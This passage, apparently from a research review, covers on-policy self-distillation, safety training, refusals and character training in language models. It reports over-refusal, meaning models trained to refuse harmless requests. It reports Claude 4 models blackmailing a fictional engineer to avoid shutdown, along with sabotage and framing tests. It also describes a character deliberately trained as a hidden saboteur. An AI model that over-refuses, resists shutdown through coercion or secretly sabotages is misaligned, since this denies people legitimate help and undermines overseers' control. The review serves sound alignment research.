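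SDPO had earlier beaten GRPO on chemistry, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of the problems. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, which appear in both training and testing, so a model can do well by confidently applying a routine. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems, SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 but fell behind GRPO at 512.

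Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, also found that self-distillation harmed models that reason at length, because its token-level signal penalised self-correction. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reviews a different explanation, that a student without access to the solutions can learn only an average of the teachers that see them. The two explanations are compatible, since an average of confident teachers may also sound confident. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared full solutions, bare answers and unrelated text as context for the teacher, and found that more detail did not necessarily improve results.

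### What a student can take from a stronger teacher

Replacing the self-teacher with a stronger model doesn't always work. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on its own samples with each of two teachers. One was a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the other was a copy of the student improved through reinforcement learning. The larger model scored slightly higher than the copy on mathematics tests, but the student learned nothing useful from it. With the copy as teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the copy.

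Li and colleagues then reversed the roles, so that the improved copy learned from its earlier version. On-policy sampling did not protect an ability that the teacher lacked, and the copy lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Training it with the seven-billion-parameter teacher had nearly the same effect, even though that teacher scored higher than the copy.

Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and offer something the student hasn't already learned. They measure compatibility by how many of the most probable next tokens the two models share. This overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in successful training runs but barely changed in failed ones. Whether a teacher offers something new is harder to check in advance, because Li and colleagues infer it mainly from the models' training histories and from which teachers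 succeed.

Outside text can create the compatibility that on-policy training needs. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model, then started on-policy distillation from the same teacher. This student finished well ahead of one trained only on-policy, and the gap did not close with further training. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, since the on-policy-only student received no extra training to make up for the fine-tuning stage. Still, the result is consistent with Thinking Machines' view that supervised fine-tuning can introduce an approach that on-policy training then strengthens.

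The teacher also helps less as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues stopped long student answers at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only two points higher after 16,000. Unlike the expert that DAgger assumes, this teacher could rarely correct a long answer that had gone wrong.

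### Testing whether an ability is latent or absent

These cases suggest the hypothesis that a model's own text works better when an ability is latent, meaning the model sometimes shows it without help, and that outside demonstrations work better when the ability is absent. An ability can also fall in between, if the model never succeeds alone but can succeed with a hint. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) draws a related distinction between a teacher that is a stronger model and one that only has more information.

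Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test so far in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*. They had three models attempt each mathematics problem 128 times and grouped the problems by success rate. They then trained the model on each group in two ways, using a copy of the model with privileged context as the teacher. The student wrote the training text in on-policy training, and the teacher wrote it in off-policy training.

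On-policy training did better than training on teacher-written text only on problems that the student already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts, teacher-written text brought a large improvement and on-policy training hardly any. The same difference appeared on 100 such problems outside the training set. A student that fails 128 times could still have a true success rate of about 2%, so correct solutions to these problems may be very rare rather than absent.

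A student writes tokens in order, which helps explain the result. Suppose it must learn a four-token name and gives each correct token a probability of 0.1 when the earlier ones are right. Only one sample in 1,000 reaches the fourth token with the first three correct, while every example in the teacher's text does. Hao and colleagues tested this with invented facts whose answers had 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Off-policy training taught all four lengths quickly. On-policy training taught the shortest answers first, and the longest still lagged at the end.

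This test supports the hypothesis for sampling, but not for phrasing. The teacher was a copy of the student, and the off-policy method had it revise the student's own attempts, so the wording of the revisions was probably familiar to the student. The results show that a student may need to see text it would not have written, but not that the text must come from a human or another model.

### Letting the teacher write part of the answer

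Hao and colleagues also developed a method that keeps most of the student's text. It finds the part of an answer that went wrong, has the teacher rewrite only that part, and trains the student on the rewrite. They tested it against on-policy and off-policy training in mathematics and two simulations, the online shop WebShop and the household world ALFWorld.

| Task and model | Before training | On-policy | Off-policy | Local rewriting |
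|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 31.8% | 42.4% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| Mathematics, Falcon3-10B | 15.1% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 23.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 23.4% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 24.4% | 18.4% | 33.1% |

The WebShop results fit the hypothesis especially well. In a category of tasks where the model already succeeded 58% of the time, on-policy and off-policy training performed about equally well. In a category where it had succeeded only 9% of the time, off-policy training raised its success rate to 43% and on-policy training raised it to 16%. Letting the teacher finish the answer after correcting the mistake gave worse results than local rewriting, so the student apparently needed outside help only at the mistake itself.

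*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* describes a method that chooses at every token whether the student or a teacher writes. The teacher is a copy of the original model with context the student lacks. The student writes by default, but the teacher writes the token when their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. In one example, the question is about a company's marketing team, and the teacher has a memo about the team's leadership in its context. The student begins a generic description, which the teacher can then only continue, so the student learns little from the teacher's predictions. On chemistry questions, the teacher's disagreement with the student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of an on-policy answer as in the last.

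The earlier chemistry experiment on forgetting gave these results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Chemistry accuracy | Change in average on older tests | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | | 72.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's text | 65.0% | −6.64 | 47.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 71.0% | −4.47 | 49.5 |
| Speculative self-distillation | 73.5% | −1.38 | 66.8 |

Adding some teacher-written tokens reduced forgetting, which conflicts with the rule that more on-policy text means better retention. Nearly all of the mixed method's advantage over on-policy training comes from the instruction-following test IFEval. On the other five tests, the mixed method averaged 64.1 and on-policy training averaged 63.9. The mixed method also trained on fewer tokens than on-policy training, but SFT used even fewer and caused the most forgetting. Because the teacher was the same model with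 extra context, the result isn't evidence that inserting human-written tokens would protect older abilities.

### Results that do not fit

A low initial success rate does not by itself make a teacher's text useful, and ALFWorld is the exception in Hao and colleagues' experiments. The model started with a low success rate there, as it did in WebShop, but off-policy training made it worse. In the hardest category, on-policy training raised the success rate from 2% to 14%, while off-policy training raised it to 10%.

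Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) pose a larger challenge in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*. They sampled solutions from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen expert and used them to train four-billion-parameter students, either through SFT or through self-distillation, in which a self-teacher was given the solutions as context and scored the student's own samples. On 3,044 image-based problems that the expert solved and the student did not, SFT on correct solutions raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and self-distillation raised it by 11.8.

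If the student lacked the ability to solve these problems, SFT should have won. But Radevski and colleagues sorted the problems by a single attempt from each model, and when they sampled the untrained student again, it solved 26.6% of them. The student already had much of the ability, so the result is less of an exception than it first appears. It also shows that an outside demonstration can help even if the student doesn't imitate its text. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to learn from closed commercial models, which supply text but not the probabilities that ordinary on-policy distillation needs.

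Giving the self-teacher solutions with wrong final answers as context worked almost as well as giving it correct ones, raising accuracy by 11.1 points. SFT on the same incorrect solutions raised it by only 2.1 points. Radevski and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions pushed most of the student's tokens in similar directions, with differences mainly near the end. Wrong answers had little chance to do harm in this test, because the expert had solved every training problem at least once and its failures were probably near misses. Also, 69% of the student's training answers reached the length limit before stating a result.

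Neither latency nor correctness explains the results on text-only mathematics. The student's average fell by 5.65 points after SFT on the expert's correct solutions and rose by 0.56 after SFT on the expert's incorrect ones. The expert was also weaker than the student on one of the three tests, scoring 62.8% against 68.6% on AIME 2025, so it was not a better source for every kind of problem.

New facts are the clearest case of knowledge a model lacks, and on them Zhu and colleagues' results with SDFT conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues. The study of speculative self-distillation, which also used the natural disasters of 2025, may explain part of the conflict. Off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth of the supervised tokens that on-policy training needed, but on-policy training eventually scored higher. The better source of text may therefore change as a student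 learns. In a related test on a fictional company's memo, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and between 1% and 5% by the end, although no schedule reduced its share.

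## Experiments on refusals and safety training

Many language models already refuse some harmful requests, so safety training mostly has to make an existing behaviour reliable. If a model's own text works best for training latent abilities, it should work well here. Researchers can also measure two side effects of refusal training: over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, and the safety tax, which is the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause.

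### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, named the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on safe answers to 1,000 harmful requests. Before this training, the model averaged 63.4% on three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful requests. Training on DirectRefusal, a set of answers with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal, cut harmful answers to 0.8% and the reasoning average to 32.5%. Training on SafeChain, a set with long reasoning written by a DeepSeek-R1 model, cut harmful answers only to 30.8%, but the reasoning average fell only to 56.3%. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop.

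A model that had learned to reason from R1 lost only one point on a science test after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggested that training on familiar data reduces performance less, though this model's harmful answers also fell by less than those of s1.1-32B.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea by having the smaller s1.1-7B restate the reasoning and answers in three safety data sets in its own words. They kept the original wherever a rewrite was too long or included comments on the task. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and answered 38.3% of harmful requests safely.

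| Safety data | Reasoning, originals | Reasoning, rewrites | Safe answers, originals | Safe answers, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting helped most with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, whose reasoning follows a fixed template, and little with STAR-1, whose reasoning varies more. Part of the tax may therefore come from repeating one pattern a thousand times, which rewriting breaks up, rather than from unfamiliar wording itself.

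Xie and colleagues also found that training on only ten examples from any of the three sets raised the share of safe answers to between 88% and 98%. The ability to refuse was already latent in the model, but ten examples did not teach it when to refuse. Before training, the model refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and afterward it refused between 48% and 70% of them.

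### ThinkSafe: refusals written by the model itself

Rewriting requires an existing safe answer. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write its own. Before each harmful request, they added an instruction telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. The model then wrote its reasoning and a refusal, and they discarded any answer that a separate safety classifier labelled unsafe. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers with the instruction removed, so that it would learn to refuse without being told to. For harmless requests, they used the model's ordinary answers.

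In theory, training on a model's own accepted answers should change it little. As in *RL's Razor*, of all the output distributions that contain only acceptable answers, the one made up of the model's own accepted answers is closest to its ordinary output in KL divergence. ThinkSafe's data for harmful requests is only close to this optimum, because the instruction to refuse can change which refusals the model writes.

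The instruction is still necessary in practice. Lee and colleagues tried leaving it out. They sampled five answers to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter once in 32 attempts, so the remaining data mostly covers requests that needed no training. Using this data for training made Qwen3-8B slightly less safe.

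The main comparison was with data from external teachers. Each cell in the table shows a failure rate, then the average score on four reasoning tests. The failure rate is the average of three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Model | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
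| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe made the Qwen models much safer with little or no loss in reasoning. SafeChain made all three less safe, which suggests that its answers were poor examples of safe behaviour, however they were worded. STAR-1 is a stronger baseline. It made R1-Distill-8B safer than ThinkSafe did, but with a three-point loss in reasoning. The external teachers for SafeChain and STAR-1 are both language models, as in most of this research, so the results don't show how self-written refusals compare with those of human experts.

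Swapping refusals between two small models tests more cleanly whether the source of the text matters. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote refusals under the same kind of instruction, then trained on the other's. Qwen's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, to well below R1-Distill's, so a weaker teacher can't fully explain the loss. R1-Distill's safety failure rate fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's refusals and by only 8 with its own, but the outside refusals also damaged reasoning more.

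ThinkSafe assumes that the model retains safety knowledge from earlier training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for a base model without safety training, and that the classifier's judgement limits the quality of the data.

### OPSA: correcting the model's current answers

ThinkSafe trains a model on its own answers, which are saved before training starts. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that training on saved answers leaves a second source of the safety tax. Their method, OPSA, applies on-policy distillation to refusals, with a frozen copy of the original model as teacher. The teacher also receives privileged context that prompts it to refuse if the request is harmful and to help if it is harmless. As in SDFT, the loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities at every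 token of the student's answer. OPSA's loss gives equal weight to forward and reverse KL.

Fu and colleagues expected this loss to concentrate on the decision to comply or refuse. To check, they compared a teacher prompted for safety with the untrained student on 500 of the student's answers to harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here" that begin a compliant answer, and much less after the thirtieth. SFT on a saved refusal does not focus on these tokens in particular. Early in the answer, the student still differed noticeably from the teacher after ThinkSafe training but matched it more closely after OPSA.

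The teacher is useful only if its context changes its behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the original model answers unsafely without the context and safely with it. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and a context turns 45 of those answers into safe ones, the rate is 45%. They wrote 30 contexts and chose the one with the highest rate. In a check on three models, contexts with higher flip rates always led to fewer harmful answers after training. However, they tried only three contexts per model, so any one model would show this ordering by chance one time in six. The rate also excludes harmless requests, so a context that makes the teacher refuse everything would score well. In this check, though, over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate.

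The safety score below is 100 minus the average of three harmful-answer rates and two over-refusal rates.

| Model | Safety: ThinkSafe | Safety: OPSA | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: ThinkSafe | Reasoning: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 69.23 | 78.08 | 61.23 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.69 | 88.18 | 51.72 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.85 | 92.90 | 71.42 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
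| R1-Distill-8B | 90.80 | 93.12 | 73.00 | 71.06 | 71.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.08 | 96.38 | 84.04 | 83.31 | 86.58 |

OPSA improved safety most on the two smallest models, by 8.85 and 5.49 points. On Qwen3-8B the gain was 0.30, and the model gave slightly more harmful answers than after ThinkSafe. Qwen3-1.7B became safer partly by becoming more cautious, and its average over-refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9%. One programming test, HumanEval, accounts for more than half of OPSA's average advantage in reasoning. In Fu and colleagues' tests of deliberate attempts to get around refusals, OPSA did better in 13 of 20 comparisons but was unreliable when the attempts adapted to the model's answers.

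These results don't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because OPSA also adds a per-token signal, a carefully chosen context for harmful requests and a second context for harmless ones. Lee and colleagues had run a simpler form of on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B, using ThinkSafe's plain instruction as the teacher's context. The resulting model had a failure rate of 28.9%, compared with 29.7% for ThinkSafe, and a reasoning average of 45.7%, compared with 44.0%. Training took 37 hours, compared with three for ThinkSafe.

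Another version of ThinkSafe changed the loss on harmless requests so that the student matched the original model's probabilities for every possible token. It had a failure rate of 26.4% and a reasoning average of 45.5%, without on-policy sampling. As with Gold-Conditioned Distillation, a richer target for fixed text produced much of the benefit.

### When the teacher is too cautious

Self-distillation can reintroduce unfamiliar style through the teacher's context. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between a refusing teacher and its student. But 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety, and they accounted for about half of the group's divergence. The teacher also became less able to steer an answer back to safety as the student's unsafe text grew longer. Their method, which shortens the student's answers and trains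 on only about 2% of the tokens, did better on both safety and reasoning than training on every token.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) built a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations, which makes it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It then applied the on-policy loss only to 50 vocabulary tokens associated with refusal. After training on 100 harmful requests and no general data, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time, down from 4.6%, while its average on general tests stayed at about 69%. Llama-3-8B's harmful-answer rate fell by only 0.2 points. For Llama-3.2-3B, applying the loss to the whole vocabulary lowered the average on mathematics and programming from 44.9% to 41.1%, so on-policy sampling alone did not prevent this decline. The method needs a model that can already refuse, and the paper's main tests include none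 designed to detect over-refusal.

The human contribution can also be a set of written principles. *PolicyAlign* (2026) shows the teacher a safety policy and trains the student on its own samples. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found that this kind of training can badly reduce helpfulness. They gave a teacher a safety constitution and used that teacher to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text. The trained model beat the original in 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness. When asked about training elephants for circuses, the original model described the methods and warned that they were abusive, while the trained model opened with a refusal.

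The constitution had made the teacher's own answers short and cautious, and Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL then concentrated the student on those answers. The student had not copied phrases from the constitution. Adding some forward KL preserved most of the helpfulness but lost nearly all of the safety gain. Showing the teacher a model answer instead of the constitution was worse for both safety and helpfulness, with win rates of 44.7% and 14.4%. To fix the problem, Wen and colleagues fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of constitution-guided answers and fuller general ones before starting on-policy training. This improved both safety and helpfulness compared with other methods.

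### Learning what not to refuse

*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty et al., 2026) compared external and self-generated training text on models that reason about images. Before safety training, LLaVA-CoT gave harmful answers in 58.1% of adversarial tests and refused 30.7% of harmless requests. Training on an external teacher's reasoning cut harmful answers to 2.8% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 71.7%. For example, when shown a picture of a basketball game and asked whether the sentence "Shoot!!" was safe, the trained model refused to answer.

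Yousaf and colleagues then had LLaVA-CoT write new answers to the same training requests. For unsafe requests, one prompt guided its reasoning about the harm and a second guided its final answer. It answered safe requests without guidance. Training on this text reduced harmful answers to 1.7%. Over-refusal was 55.9%, much lower than with the external teacher but still 25 points above the original model. In a second model, R1-OneVision, self-generated text led to less over-refusal than the external teacher's text (58.7% against 69.5%) but slightly more harmful answers (2.6% against 1.3%).

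Most of the safety improvement came from the guidance. Training LLaVA-CoT on its own answers without guidance left the rate of harmful answers at 51.4%. A general safety instruction lowered the rate to 40.5%, and guiding the reasoning lowered it to 29.9%. It fell to 1.7% only when the second prompt also guided the final answer. The externally taught model's over-refusal barely showed in standard tests of visual reasoning, where it averaged 61.1% and the original model averaged 61.5%.

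Some developers need a model to refuse only some requests on a topic. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training only on refusals raised the refusal rate on targeted requests from 9.5% to 84.8% and cut unsafe answers on general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%, which a test that counted only harmful answers would have missed.

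Including helpful answers to harmless requests in the training data reduced over-refusal. The rate was 15.2% with answers from an external model and 5.2% with the model's own answers to nearly the same requests, although unsafe answers were somewhat more common in the second case. A classifier had checked only the model's own answers, so checking may explain some of the difference. The result suggests that self-generated text can help by showing a model how to keep answering, as well as how to refuse.

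The content of the training data also made a large difference. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and added the model's own answers to the harmless requests to its training data. On new pairs, the refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for harmless requests, but only from 91.9% to 87.7% for harmful ones.

They also found a gap in self-generated data. With one attempt per request, the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal for about 20% of harmful requests. The usual procedure silently drops these requests, though they may be the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failure rate to 0.2%.

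People decide which requests the model should refuse, even when the model writes every answer. López-Ávila and colleagues describe where to draw the line between manipulation and legitimate political information as a choice to be made openly for each deployment. Refusing is also a narrow part of having values. Much of it comes down to a choice between two responses in the first few tokens, whereas helping someone with a moral dilemma takes good judgement throughout the answer, which training on ethical reasoning tries to teach.

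## Experiments on teaching values and character

An example of good conduct usually contains a decision, some reasons for it and a style of speaking. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on all of these together, without marking which part the author cared about. To advise someone on a new moral dilemma, the model has to apply the reasons to a case that the examples did not cover. Experiments on values therefore test both what a model copies and what it carries over to new situations.

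### From written answers to written principles

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI introduced PALMS, a process for adapting a language model to a chosen set of values. They wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on sensitive topics, prepared a small set of answers by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported in *LIMA* (2023) that a small, carefully chosen set of answers, most of them written by people, could turn a raw model into a capable assistant. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to answer in. If the same is true of values, example answers mostly select a character the model can already play and can't easily add a judgment it lacks.

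In Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, people wrote a short list of principles instead of examples of harmless answers. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles, revised it, and was then trained on the revisions. In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People still judged how helpful answers were.

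Developers have since used similar methods to shape a model's whole character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of this process in *Open Character Training* (2025). For each of eleven characters, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". GLM 4.5 Air answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the student model answered the same questions without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the student, making GLM's answers more probable relative to the student's own.

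In the last stage, the student generated 10,000 reflections on its own character, in response to prompts such as a request for a long biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. It then trained on all of this text, which Maiya and colleagues wanted to fill in details that the constitution left out. The resulting characters were harder to break than characters created by a prompt or by changing the model's activations, and the model's general abilities hardly changed.

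The procedure also works for bad character, since one of the eleven characters trained was a saboteur who hides malice in helpful advice. The experiments don't show whose wording is best, because no version of the training used answers written by people. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) calls character training largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

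### Correct conduct with and without good reasons

The most detailed public experiments come from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured such behaviour with three kinds of test, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

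Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on examples of correct conduct. Claude generated scenarios much like the tests and responded to them, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning at the time worked even less well. They think that this preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognizing good conduct in these situations.

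Next, they gave Claude extra instructions while it was responding and removed them before training, as ThinkSafe does for refusals. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

The assistant behaved correctly in both sets but explained itself differently. In one transcript without the instruction, it compares the goals of a ship-repair service at length and dismisses sabotage in a couple of sentences. In one with the instruction, it considers whether changing performance data would falsify records, acknowledges that the metric is unfair, and looks for a proper way to object. Differences in set size don't explain the result, because some of the comparisons came out much the same when every set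 had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

The most efficient training set was the one least like the tests. In its examples, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks wants automated defences to act more often without human approval. Claude declines to pick a new threshold alone, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

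To make this set, Claude wrote dilemmas based on sections of its constitution and improved the wording of the users' messages. It then answered each message, with a relevant part of the constitution included in its instructions. Finally, a new instance of Claude read the conversation and the same part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that part better.

| Training text for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
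|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for correct conduct | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios answered under added instructions | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice without improving the users' messages | 2% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Without the final rewrite, the advice was almost useless as training data, even though Claude had written it with the constitution in view. Added instructions had been enough for the test-like scenarios, so a rewrite isn't always necessary. It may matter more when the training examples differ more from the situations the model will face. The comparison can't show which changes made the rewritten answers more effective for training, since a rewrite can alter an answer's length and general quality as well as its reasons.

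Claude wrote the text in every row, including the rows with poor results, so familiar wording can't explain the differences in results. If familiar wording were enough, the filtered transcripts, which were samples of Claude's ordinary responses, should have worked well. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that a model also needs to learn why the behaviour is good.

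No person wrote any of the training answers, so that conclusion is not evidence against human exemplars, though it is sometimes read that way. The experiments show that answers with correct conduct but thin reasoning teach little, and that answers revised against a written standard can teach much more. A thoughtful ethicist's answers might have done better or worse than Claude's revisions. People did supply the constitution, the description of the behaviour they were worried about, and guidance on what made a scenario realistic.

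### When reasons help a model generalise

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons on a much simpler habit. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it about gifts, facts and technical problems. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training solution began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. It stayed just as high when the boxed answers themselves did not count towards the loss, so the model had learned the general habit from a statement of it.

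A control complicates the explanation, because an opening sentence that never mentioned boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this, though the sentence may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer.

Another experiment trained a small model to care about animal welfare. One training question asked whether there was any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it. Every version of the answer recommended moving the spider, but the reasons differed. Some versions said that spiders may be able to suffer, while another said that moving the spider avoids mess and that spiders eat pests. Only training on the answers that mentioned suffering made the model show much more concern for animals in new situations. The same recommendation can therefore teach different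 values, depending on the reason given.

Giving reasons for rules does not always help. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that models trained on the same rules with different justifications, or none, behaved similarly after reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), declarative phrasing improved character training, but adding worked examples to the constitution generally did not help and often made results worse.

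### Documents about values

Developers can also teach a constitution through documents about it, such as invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and student essays. Kutasov and colleagues compared these with chats containing the same information. For each document, Claude wrote a question a user might ask about the assistant's values and used a lightly rephrased version of the document as the answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up fewer details about it than those trained on the chats. The difference was small on open-ended questions about values.

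Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this follows from how models acquire knowledge. During pretraining, a model learns facts from documents, and from chats it mostly learns how to use what it knows. So if the assistant in a chat recites a fact the model doesn't know, the model may learn the fact, or it may learn that the assistant confidently invents answers to questions of this kind. The same problem arises when an annotator looks up a date and the training text leaves out the lookup. A third-person document avoids this problem because the assistant isn't the one making the claim.

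In these experiments, models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less, even though the later chat training was generic. Training on a large set of documents and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories described how a character reached a decision, and most had nothing to do with blackmail. The gains lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. However, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

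Other developers have had less success with documents. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes experiments on Gemini 3 Flash. With a list of traits in its prompt, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote chat answers and then refined them. Training Flash on these answers improved its behavior in four kinds of unfamiliar test, including long conversations with a simulated client who has delusions. Training on documents also helped in most tests, but the team spent many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's abilities. The team's early models could name the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

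Even sensible examples can teach the wrong lesson when they share a pattern. To teach good judgment about when to act, Google DeepMind wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was unclear. The trained model asked for clarification even when the request was "What is 1+1?", because the set contained too few cases where the assistant should simply answer. The team now searches its training sets for repeated patterns and considers critique and rewriting the most important stage. This agrees with Anthropic's result.

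In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose well, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose badly. They then trained both copies, and a third that had seen neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. The good documents improved answers to multiple-choice questions close to the training stories. In more realistic chats, both sets tended to help, and the good one had no consistent advantage. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies performed about equally well overall.

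OpenAI's result may differ from Anthropic's because the documents and the training that followed were different. OpenAI's documents were about fictional AIs in a fixed range of scenarios, while Anthropic's described the character that Claude was meant to have. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic went on to train its models with rewards for harmless behaviour. Documents may work best by preparing a model to learn from later examples.

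Model Spec Midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains a model on documents about a specification of its values, then on chat answers that apply it. De la Fuente and Conmy took two released versions of Qwen3-32B, one with the document stage and one without, and continued training them on harmless, unrelated answers. At its worst point, the version without the document stage had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, compared with 39% for the other. They ran this test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

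Teaching character earlier in training may shape a model's priorities more deeply. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), two models learned about the intended character from the first token of pretraining. Their value rankings showed 75% and 65% agreement with the priorities another AI model had inferred from their constitution, compared with 28% to 32% for models trained by other methods.

### Whose wording teaches a value?

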